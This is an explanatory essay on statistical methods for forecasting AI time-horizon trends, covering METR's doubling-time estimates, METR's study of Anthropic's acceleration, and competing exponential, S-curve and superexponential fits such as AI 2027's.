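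b = Σ(t − t̄)(z − z̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where Σ means adding up over the models. The slope is in doublings per month if t is in months, so the doubling time is D = 1/b.

Lee gives rounded horizons and release dates for four well-known models, which are enough to try this out.

| Model | Months after March 2023 | Time horizon | z (log₂ of minutes) | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 4 minutes | 2.00 | 3.2 minutes |
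| o1 | 21 | 40 minutes | 5.32 | 65 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 3 hours | 7.49 | 3.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 hours | 9.49 | 8.1 hours |

The average date is month 21.25 and the average z is 6.08. The numerator is 144.7 and the denominator is 700.75, so the slope is 0.207 doublings a month and the doubling time is 4.8 months.

A model's influence on the slope depends on how far its release date is from the average. Doubling o1's horizon would barely change the slope, because o1 came out close to the average date. GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, at the two ends of the date range, largely determine the result. Without GPT-4 the doubling time falls to 3.4 months, and without Opus 4.6 it rises to 5.5. Moving Opus 4.6's horizon alone from the bottom of METR's interval to the top shortens the doubling time from 5.5 months to 3.9.

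### Why a good fit proves little

People often defend a trend by citing its R², the share of the variation in z that the line accounts for. A value of 1 means that every point is on the line. The four models above give 0.97, which sounds like strong evidence of a constant growth rate.

But almost any steadily rising series has a high R², because most of the variation is the rise itself. If the growth rate doubles exactly halfway through a series of evenly spaced, noise-free points, a single straight line fitted to the logarithm still has an R² of 0.97. If the logarithm instead follows half a parabola, starting flat and steadily steepening, the R² is 0.94. A high R² therefore can't rule out that the doubling time has halved.

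METR's switch from TH1 to TH1.1 shows how little R² responds to a change in the growth rate. The R² of the trend since 2019 fell slightly, while the estimated growth rate for recent models rose a good deal.

The gaps between the points and the line are more informative. In the worked example, GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 are above the line and the two models between them are below it. An accelerating trend would produce that pattern, but with only four models, chance could also produce it.

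### From seven months to under four

METR's January 2026 comparison of its two suites gives doubling times in days, here with 95% confidence intervals where METR published them.

| Models fitted | TH1 tasks | TH1.1 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 (with TH1 values for the oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Moving down a column changes the models but not the tasks. On the old tasks alone, the doubling time falls from 196 days to 109 when the fit starts in 2024, so the faster rate doesn't depend on the new suite. The early evidence for that rate came from very few models. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's original report used six data points to suggest a doubling every three to five months since 2024.

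Differences across a row mostly reflect the change in tasks, though METR re-tested only some of the models. For models since 2023, switching to the new tasks shortens the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, but a doubling time about 20% shorter means 26% more doublings a year.

Two models that METR scored on both suites show how changing only the tasks affects the estimated doubling time. On TH1, the original GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes. That is 5.7 doublings in a little over 32 months, or one every 5.6 months. On TH1.1, their horizons were 3.5 and 320 minutes. That is 6.5 doublings over the same period, or one every 5.0 months.

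METR's November 2026 estimate of the doubling time, across TH1.1 and TH2, is about 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is longer than the 89 days in the table, so it doesn't show a further speed-up, although the models and tasks differ and METR had corrected some recent horizons downwards in March. Combining the suites could also make models tested on TH2 seem to have improved more than they did, if TH2's tasks are easier for AI than TH1.1's at the same stated length. Running the same models on both suites, as METR did in January, would test for this.

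The choice between these rates makes a large difference within a year. A trend that starts at five hours in late November 2025 and doubles every 196 days reaches about 21 hours by the end of 2026. If it doubles every 131 days, it reaches 42 hours, and if it doubles every 89 days, more than 110. Cotra's January forecast put the 80th percentile for the end of 2026 at around 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra was at about that level in September.

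### How many observations there really are

METR tested 33 models on TH1, but only 17 of them were the best of their time. On TH1.1 it tested 14, of which 11 were the best of their time. Even these leading models are not fully independent data points, because a company usually builds each model on the methods of the last one, and METR tests all of them on the same tasks.

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It redraws task families, tasks and runs at random from those it has, refits the line, and repeats this many times. The interval shows how much the doubling time might have differed with another sample of similar tasks. METR doesn't redraw the models, so the interval doesn't account for chance in which models companies released.

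METR points out that its intervals are for an entirely new set of tasks, but 155 of TH1.1's 228 tasks come from TH1. The two suites' estimates should therefore be closer together than the intervals imply. This means the change between them may be more than noise, even though the TH1.1 doubling time since 2023 is inside the TH1 interval.

Redrawing tasks can't reveal an error that most of the long tasks share. Suppose that METR overestimates long tasks more than short ones, so that each doubling of its stated length is only a 1.8-fold increase in the true length. The true doubling time is then

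D / log₂ 1.8

which turns 3.6 months into 4.2. Over ten doublings of stated length, from one minute to about 17 hours, the overestimate grows to nearly threefold. Most of the longest tasks in TH1.1 have only estimated times, so an error of that size is possible, and it would make every recent estimate of the doubling time too short.

### Showing that a trend has changed

A broken line, with one slope before a break date and a steeper one after it, is a simple way to describe a speed-up. It always fits the data at least as well as a straight line, because it has two more numbers to adjust, the second slope and the break date.

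In the worked example, a broken line with a doubling time of 6.3 months until about March 2025, and 3.0 months from then on, passes exactly through the points for all four models. But a broken line has four adjustable numbers and there are only four points to fit, so the exact fit is little evidence that AI progress doubled its pace that month.

Choosing the break by eye has the same effect in larger data sets. Noise makes some stretches of any series look steeper than others, so an analyst who looks for the sharpest bend will find one. An ordinary significance test on that bend is too lenient, because it assumes the analyst fixed the date before looking at the data. A fairer test generates many artificial series with one constant slope and realistic noise, searches each for its sharpest bend, and counts how often that bend is at least as sharp as the one in the actual data. The noise should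 include errors that models share, such as those from a batch of new tasks that are all a little too easy.

Another way is to use cross-validation, which tests how well each candidate curve predicts data it wasn't fitted to. A curve that fits the noise in one part of the data tends to predict the rest poorly. Epoch AI ran this test on its data from 2023 onwards. On the three measures that showed a speed-up, the best predictor was a pair of separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had both jumped ahead and improved roughly two to three times as fast. There is also a reason to expect this split apart from the data, since reasoning models work differently. But the agreement between measures is weaker evidence than it looks if, as Lewis suspects, the ECI and the time horizon bend together because of how each combines its tests.

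A one-time jump can easily look like a faster trend in a fit. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months over a two-year period, but also jumps fourfold once, at the midpoint. A straight line through evenly spaced models from those two years gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, even though the underlying rate hasn't changed.

The jump equals two doublings, so with a doubling time of 7 months, the trend reaches every later threshold 14 months sooner. If the doubling time had instead fallen from 7 months to 3.7, the remaining wait for each threshold would shrink by almost half. Forecasters can tell which has happened only with data from well after the jump.

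### METR's study inside Anthropic

In 2026 METR tested for a speed-up using data that outsiders rarely see. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Zvi adds that the data covered the past efficiency of Anthropic's training methods and its spending on running agents.

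The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the slope of the index since October 2025 was 1.9 times its earlier slope, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An interval scale is enough for this comparison. The ratio means that Anthropic was making about two years of its earlier progress per year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that this is roughly the pace that Anthropic's own safety policy treats as a threshold.

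METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts an 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that almost every version gave a result near 2. The extremes were 1.1 and 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. METR also considered the interviews and unpublished data, and concludes overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. It makes sense that this range is wider than the interval for the index, because that interval comes from a single way of doing the analysis.

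If METR chose October 2025 as the date of the break because the index bends there, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow. But the date has some outside support, since Rodriguez notes that Claude became able to write code by itself for hours around then.

Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three, whose training ended between July and October. They are at the end of the series, where each model has the most influence on the slope. Including them makes the estimate more current but harder for outsiders to check.

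We can't tell from a change in slope what caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, an 80% share would mean that AI assistance alone raised it to about 1.7 and other causes added the remaining 0.2.

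The published evidence for the 80% is thin. Rodriguez cites Anthropic's own figures, which show that Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish early in the year, but about a quarter by August, under human supervision. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

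Stronger evidence may exist, but Anthropic redacted most of it from METR's roughly 100-page report. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. AP reports that METR's team also had some disagreements of its own. Readers can examine the reasoning behind the 1.9 but mostly have to take the 80% on trust.

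### Other explanations for the speed-up

Toby Ord reads the index as showing a one-off jump. As Rodriguez recounts, Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings such a gain in ability, and that after allowing for this the index has risen only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR's conclusion rests mainly on other evidence, and that the index is just the part that wasn't redacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. Shlegeris's reply explains why METR might be right, but it doesn't answer Ord's point about the index, and outsiders can't assess the redacted evidence.

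Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's later progress may look faster because its earlier scores were too low or its early progress was unusually slow. Alternatively, rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. Their inflated scores would then raise the earlier part of the combined trend and make the later speed-up look too small. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced by it.

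METR's public time horizons are another rough check. Between Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 40. That is a doubling every 3.2 months, close to the rate METR had already found for models since 2024. If the whole field had doubled its pace in October 2025, the doubling time should have been closer to a month and a half. The observed rate fits the catch-up explanation, but only weakly, because the plausible range for GPT-6 Astra's horizon, 12 to 270 hours, is consistent with a doubling time of anything from 1.7 to 7.5 months.

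A forecaster should therefore be careful about using 1.9 for AI in general, because it describes Anthropic's progress relative to its own past. The all-developer ratio of 1.4 is a better guide to when anyone will build a model at a given level, and 1.9 is more relevant to how soon Anthropic's next models will arrive.

Spending is another possible cause. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson mentions that the figures might really show diminishing returns to money or hardware. Suppose an index gains a fixed number of points each time research spending doubles. If spending used to double every 12 months and now doubles every six, the index rises twice as fast, although research is no more productive. If spending instead now doubles every four months and the index rises only 1.9 times as fast, each doubling of spending buys over a third less progress than before.

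METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company also pays for experiments, staff and the tokens its agents use. Spending and AI assistance also overlap as explanations, since a company that gives its agents more work uses more AI and spends more money. Plotting the index against total research spending would show whether each dollar now produces more progress or Anthropic is simply spending faster.

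Hanson also lists doubts about the measure itself, including that developers may be training for the benchmarks. METR acknowledges that the AECI concentrates on work that is easy to check, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Benchmarks could also understate a speedup. Rodriguez notes that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks haven't started rising much faster, even though it has been solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

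## Testing whether growth is exponential, S-shaped or faster

A doubling time fully describes a trend only if every doubling takes equally long. Successive doublings take longer on an S-curve and less time in superexponential growth. Curves of all three kinds can fit METR's data reasonably well, but they cross a given threshold years apart, or never cross it.

### The formulas

The S-curve that forecasters usually fit is the logistic curve,

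y(t) = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − tᵢ)/D))

where K is the ceiling and tᵢ is the inflection point. Long before tᵢ, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the curve is nearly an exponential with doubling time D. At tᵢ it reaches half its ceiling, so it can't double again.

The simplest superexponential curve is the hyperbola,

y(t) = C / (T − t)

where C is a constant and T is the date on which the formula gives infinity. The quantity doubles each time the remaining wait until T halves. If T is 64 months away, the first doubling takes 32 months, the second 16 and the third 8.

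The three shapes differ in how the growth rate, in doublings per month, depends on the level already reached. An exponential's growth rate is always 1/D. A hyperbola's rises in proportion to y. A logistic curve's is

(1/D) · (1 − y/K)

so at a tenth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by a tenth.

### Two ceilings, one early record

Suppose two time horizons both start at one minute and at first double about every seven months. One has a ceiling of 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, and the other has a ceiling of 100,000 minutes, or about ten months of human work.

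| Months | Ceiling of 1,000 minutes | Ceiling of 100,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 28 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 42 | 60 | 64 |
| 56 | 204 | 255 |
| 70 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 84 | 804 | 3,935 |
| 112 | 985 | 39,590 |

The exponential and S-shaped curves stay within about 6% of each other for the first three and a half years. Even when the S-shaped curve reaches its inflection point, around month 70, they differ only by a factor of two, and METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon spans a wider range than that.

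The ceiling is hard to estimate because, under the growth-rate formula, small differences in doubling time imply very different ceilings. If the doubling time has risen from 7 months to 7.8, growth has slowed by 10% and the ceiling is ten times the current value. If it has risen only to 7.1, the ceiling is about a hundred times the current value. METR's 2025 interval for the doubling time ran from 5.5 to 7.9 months, which is far too wide to distinguish 7.1 months from 7.8.

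METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. The first is that when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. The second is that METR has seen no sign of growth slowing down. The first is a good reason to distrust any fitted ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling.

Epidemiologists have the same problem, even though they have better data and a well-understood mechanism. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a standard epidemic model, extended to include lockdowns, to Spain's daily count of active COVID-19 cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. The model fitted these data well, but its 95% range for future cases included both a curve that flattened and one that kept growing exponentially. It gave only a 26% chance that the lockdown would bring cases to a peak. Cases peaked around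 18 April, perhaps partly because of stricter measures that began on 30 March.

Even when Castro and colleagues fitted the growth phase of a complete, error-free simulated epidemic, the range of possible futures widened quickly. They also warn against inferring too much from a slowdown, because growth in their model slows after a lockdown whether the epidemic is about to shrink or is only settling into a slower exponential. A slowdown in AI progress would be ambiguous in the same way.

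### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint dated 9 February 2026, that METR's data fit levelling-off about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

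Those errors are in squared minutes, so the typical miss was about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 for the exponential. Measuring errors in minutes gives the newest models nearly all the weight. A curve that puts GPT-2's horizon at 20 seconds instead of 2 is off by a factor of ten but only 0.3 minutes, while a 20% error on GPT-5 is 27 minutes. A single 71-minute miss on a recent model would account for the exponential's entire error.

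METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a given percentage counts equally for every model. This choice affects the estimated doubling time even when the curve is exponential in both cases. For example, GPT-4 has a horizon of 4 minutes, o1 has 40 minutes and GPT-5 has 3 hours. An exponential fitted to the logarithms of these horizons doubles every 5.5 months. One fitted to the minutes themselves doubles every 3.7 months and puts GPT-4 below one minute, because an error of three minutes adds little to the total error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison isn't fair, since each curve was the best under a different measure of error.

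### Base ability and reasoning

The preprint's second model gives a reason why progress might level off. It treats a model's time horizon as the product of two parts:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Each part follows its own S-curve, and the reasoning part is zero for models not trained to reason. On this account, growth from larger models and more data was flattening out when developers began training models to reason, which kept the total rising. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

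Ge and colleagues also tried a version in which both parts grow exponentially. Its error was 2,875, against 204 for the S-curve version, which they take as evidence that S-shaped growth is more plausible within their model. But METR's plain exponential, which is the special case of the all-exponential version with γ₂ at zero, had an error of 340. A more general curve can't fit worse than its special case if both are fitted to minimize the same error. The two-part versions were instead fitted to the models' successes on individual tasks, so the errors in minutes are a poor guide to which version is right.

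They also prove a theorem about a simplified model, in which capability is the product of k S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with α at least 2

Here x is time and σ is the logistic function from METR's success curve. Before the first inflection point, f grows like e^(kx), an exponential. After the last one it is nearly flat, between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. In between, it is roughly

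exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²)

The growth rate in this middle stretch is k − x/α, which falls steadily to zero. It is roughly the number of technologies still improving. If three technologies together double capability every 7 months, two will double it every 10.5 months and the last one every 21.

The theorem is correct, but a product of this kind can only slow down, while METR's trend sped up after 2024. The theorem doesn't describe the two-part model that Ge and colleagues fitted, which can speed up because the 1 in its bracket leaves base ability unchanged until reasoning arrives. In both cases, every part has a ceiling, and Ge and colleagues say that levelling off without a new breakthrough is built into their model.

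If breakthroughs keep coming, a series of S-curves can add up to an exponential. For example, if a breakthrough every 21 months multiplies the time horizon by eight, the horizon doubles every seven months on average. Ge and colleagues read METR's forecast as a bet that such breakthroughs will continue, and say that the bet can be judged only from knowledge of the field, not by curve fitting.

### What the next models did

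The single S-curve's forecast failed almost at once. The preprint's text doesn't state the curve's ceiling, but its other numbers give an upper limit. The mean squared error was 27 over 15 models, so the curve can't have missed any model by more than 20 minutes. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point with a horizon of 137 minutes, so the curve was at 157 minutes or less at the inflection point. The ceiling is twice that value, or at most about five hours. METR's switch to a new task suite raised GPT-5's horizon by a factor of 1.55, and the same adjustment would raise the upper limit to about eight hours.

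METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February, eleven days after the preprint's date. It now estimates the model's time horizon at 12 hours. In May it added Claude Mythos, with a horizon of about 16 hours.

The two-part model lasted longer because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Both turned out too low. METR's original trend line, which reaches 167 hours in mid-2029, was at about four hours in mid-2026. The two-part model's forecast could at most roughly double from there, to about 8 hours, or 13 on the new suite, because it had reasoning at its inflection point and base ability nearly flat. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, about three times the 13-hour limit, though the bottom of its plausible range is 12 hours, just below that limit.

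In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander gives the preprint first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". Second place goes to forecasts, made year after year, that solar installations would level off, and third to repeated UN projections that falling birth rates would stabilize. Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects to assuming that this happens just when someone analyses it. He argues that anyone who predicts a plateau should either model what causes it or expect the trend to continue for about as long as it already has.

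That criticism is fair to the fitted curve but less so to the paper's main claim, which is that the data can't settle the question. Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said they only wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one. Their S-curve, with its ceiling of a few hours, failed, but that is no evidence against a ceiling of 1,000 hours.

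The sequel, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats the modest aim and the claim that the inflection point has passed, and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The evidence supports the modest aim much better than it supports the title.

### The superexponential curve in AI 2027

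The timelines model behind AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, allows for faster-than-exponential growth. It forecasts when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. In the simpler of its two methods, the forecasters Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic each gave about 40% probability to exponential growth in the 80% time horizon and about 40% to superexponential growth.

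On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. These times form a geometric series, and infinitely many of them add up to only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. As a formula, with D₀ for the first doubling time and α for the reduction,

y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − αt/D₀)^p, where p = ln 2 / −ln(1 − α)

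With α at 0.1, p is 6.6, so the curve is a steeper relative of the hyperbola and reaches infinity at t = D₀/α.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal pointed out that this date depends only on the first doubling time and the reduction. A curve that started at a nanosecond would still cross a threshold of a trillion years before the 45 months were up. After that date the formula gives meaningless results, such as a complex number for 2030. The forecasters nevertheless fixed the reduction at 10% without allowing for any uncertainty.

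The curve could still be a useful approximation for a few years if there were good reasons for its shape, but Titotal found the reasons weak. One was that the delay between training models and releasing them had shrunk, but this makes progress by release date look faster than it is. Another was that longer tasks need few extra skills, so going from week-long to year-long tasks might be about half as hard as going from hour-long to week-long ones. Titotal doubted this for language models because they have far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from. A third was the recent speed-up, but many other curves fit it too.

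Titotal demonstrated the last point by refitting the superexponential curve to METR's data and also fitting a curve in which the logarithm of the horizon follows a parabola. Each curve had three adjustable numbers, and the two fits looked almost identical. But the superexponential curve forecast an infinite horizon by 2030, while the parabolic one forecast a horizon of a few months.

The model also sped up all its curves, including the one labelled exponential, to account for AI helping with research. Applied to past years, this adjustment implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI was 3 to 30%.

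The second method, which the forecasters preferred, included an S-curve for scores on METR's RE-Bench tasks. They assumed a ceiling of 2.0, well above the 1.5 they assigned to the best human, and reported that varying it from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. A ceiling of 1.4 would have meant that AI never matched the best human. Titotal also found that the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves instead of the fitted curve.

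### The reply, and the curve's record so far

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thanked titotal, promised to fix several errors and paid a $500 bounty for finding them. They disagreed with the core of the critique, and Lifland defended publishing even a flawed model because it lets others examine the reasoning and improve on it.

Lifland's revised version made the size of the reduction uncertain and moved the median date in the preferred method to 2030. It also gave the curve about a 90% chance of eventually becoming superexponential, often after a period of ordinary exponential growth. Titotal welcomed the first change but saw no justification for delaying the start of superexponential growth. The project has since built a successor, the AI Futures Model, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that one of its researchers has published a simplified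 version.

There is now enough data for a rough check of the original forecast. Using Jurkovic's central values and including the research speed-ups, titotal calculated that the superexponential curve would reach an 80% horizon of a month and a half (about 250 working hours) in mid-2026. The best value on METR's chart at that time was 4 hours, so the forecast was far too fast.

Without the speed-ups, the superexponential curve has been much more accurate. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15-minute horizon in February 2025, it gives 9.2 hours for September 2026. The ECI scores that Naam converts into 80% horizons imply about 9 hours for OpenAI's models that autumn. But a plain exponential that doubles every 3.7 months gives nearly the same figure, 8.8 hours. The two forecasts diverge later, reaching 69 hours for the exponential and 344 for the superexponential curve in August 2027. The forecasters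 seem to have been right to expect faster growth than METR's seven-month trend, but the data don't yet favor their curve over a faster exponential.

A temporary speed-up would also fit the data. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. By then, reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, would take up a sizable share of computing power, so the amount used for it could no longer grow faster than the rest.

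### When growth really heads for infinity

The usual reason to expect superexponential growth is feedback, with better AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what kind of growth this feedback could produce. Many models assume that a capability A grows at the rate

dA/dt = k · A^r

Growth is exponential when r is 1, but if r is even slightly higher, A reaches infinity on a finite date. AI 2027's basic curve corresponds to an r of 1.15.

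This equation leaves out growth that is superexponential but finite on every date, which happens if A grows at the rate A · log A. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows at 10% a month, then 20%, then 30%. If the growth rate keeps rising by the same amount each month, the measure's logarithm follows a parabola and never becomes infinite.

Ord's main argument is about the generation time, which is how long one round of the feedback takes. Designing and training a new model takes months, and building a new kind of chip factory can take much longer. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, only a limited number fit in before any date. Each adds a finite improvement, so the total stays finite, however large the improvements are. Growth can reach infinity by a given date only if the rounds shrink towards zero fast enough. Rounds of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on add up to 4 years,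 but rounds of 1 year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on have no finite total, even though they also shrink towards zero.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time can approach zero. One plausible path starts with exponential growth at the pace of human research, speeds up as AI shortens each generation, settles into a faster exponential once generations can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. A forecaster who saw only the middle of that path might fit a hyperbola to it. Infobae reported a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, which is consistent with such a path but equally consistent with a single step up to a new constant rate.

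According to Ord, whether A reaches infinity depends on the whole future course of growth, so measurements over a limited period can't settle it without strong assumptions about the formula. A value of r above 1 is only limited evidence of an explosion.

An AI agent could have an infinite time horizon without being infinitely intelligent. Ord compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs between failures. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of a task, and that this falls by one percentage point a month. Its 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the hourly failure rate, so it starts at 7 hours and reaches 14 hours after five months, 69 hours after nine and infinity after ten. The horizon follows a hyperbola only because the error rate on one kind of task has fallen steadily to zero.

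### A hyperbola that ran out

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula in *Science* that matched estimates of world population going back about two thousand years:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero on Friday, 13 November 2026, and the article's title is "Doomsday" followed by that date. On that day, three weeks ago, the world's population was a little over 8 billion.

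| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |

The Wharton S-curve failed quickly, but this formula was never off by much more than 10% for forty years, and in 1975 the real population was higher than it predicted. It also had a plausible mechanism, since more people produce more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. But better technology stopped leading to faster population growth as families chose to have fewer children.

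The formula's failure showed in the growth rate much earlier than in the population. Actual growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year. By 2000 the formula implied growth of 3.7% a year, but the actual rate was about 1.3%. The population it predicted for that year was still only 12% too high. Someone testing a superexponential forecast of AI should therefore check whether doubling times are still getting shorter, as well as whether new models are near the curve.

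### How to compare the curves

A fair comparison requires fitting every curve with the same measure of error. A log scale suits time horizons, because their estimates are mostly off by a factor rather than a fixed amount. The comparison should include curves that level off as well as curves that speed up. In its study of acceleration, Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, but none that leveled off. Several of the accelerating curves predicted about equally well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

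The next step is cross-validation, which here means fitting a curve without the latest models and checking how well it predicts them. The hidden models have to be the latest ones because a curve that can fill a gap between two known models may still be useless for forecasting beyond the last one. Epoch AI repeated this test from many starting dates, adding one model at a time and scoring the predictions mainly over the following six months. Hiding points at random suits other questions, such as how human time relates to difficulty, which Nguyen and Fithian tested this way without using release dates.

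This small version of the test uses the rounded horizons from Lee for GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5. The curves are fitted to the logarithms of those horizons and use no data from after August 2025. The faster exponential is fitted only to o1 and GPT-5.

| Curve | February 2026 | September 2026 | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 5.5 months | 5 hours | 13 hours | May 2028 |
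| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | 5 hours | 13 hours | July 2028 |
| Faster exponential, doubling every 3.7 months | 9 hours | 35 hours | May 2027 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 9 hours | 45 hours | January 2027 |
| Hyperbola | infinite since September 2025 | infinite | before February 2026 |
| METR's estimate for the best model | 12 hours | about 40 hours | |

The ceiling of 1,000 hours is an assumption, because these points can't be used to estimate one. On a logarithmic axis, an S-curve only bends downwards, while the points for the three models bend upwards, so raising the ceiling always improves the fit.

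The hyperbola is clearly wrong. METR also found that an exponential fitted data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola or a straight line did. The 5.5-month exponential and the S-curve were too low for both hidden points, though METR's wide intervals leave them barely possible. The faster exponential and the curve with shrinking doubling times both did well. The small differences between those two are not meaningful, because there were only two hidden points and most human times in the newest suite are estimates.

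The last step is to report when the remaining curves diverge enough for new data to decide between them. In May 2027, the faster exponential gives 155 hours and the curve with shrinking doubling times gives about 610, a fourfold gap. If METR can measure tasks that long, testing a model released around then could distinguish the two. An S-curve and the exponential it starts from differ by a factor of two only when the exponential reaches the S-curve's ceiling. A ceiling of 1,000 hours would therefore be hard to detect until the exponential was close to 1,000 hours, well after both curves had passed METR's one-month threshold.

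## Judging how long the trend will continue

Curve fitting can't show where a trend's ceiling is, so a forecaster needs some other reason to think growth will last long enough. Sceptics often answer that every exponential ends, which is true of physical quantities. The cost of training a leading model has grown 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the computing cost of a current training run at about $500 million. At that rate, within about ten years a single run would cost as much as the world economy produces in a year. A time horizon has no such limit, since AGI would have an infinite one, as Kwa and colleagues note, but the computing power that drives its growth is limited.

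To forecast whether a trend will reach a threshold, we only need to judge whether growth will continue until then. GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026, about two doublings short of METR's one-month threshold of 167 hours. Two doublings would take about 7 months at the recent rate or 14 months at the older one, so a limit that applies in ten years doesn't affect this forecast.

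### Forecasting from a trend's age

The simplest way to estimate how much longer a trend will last is to use only its age. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recommends this method for processes that nobody understands, and uses it to estimate a 22% chance that the AI trend will end within two years.

Let t be the trend's age and T its total lifetime. Suppose the present is equally likely to be at any point in that lifetime, so that t/T is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The trend ends within x more years if T is less than t + x, which means that t/T is greater than t/(t + x). The chance of that is

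P(ends within x years) = 1 − t/(t + x) = x/(t + x)

Alexander counts seven years of AI scaling, starting in 2019, so the chance that it ends within the next two years is 2/9, or 22%. The chance reaches one half over a period as long as the trend has already lasted, which here is another seven years.

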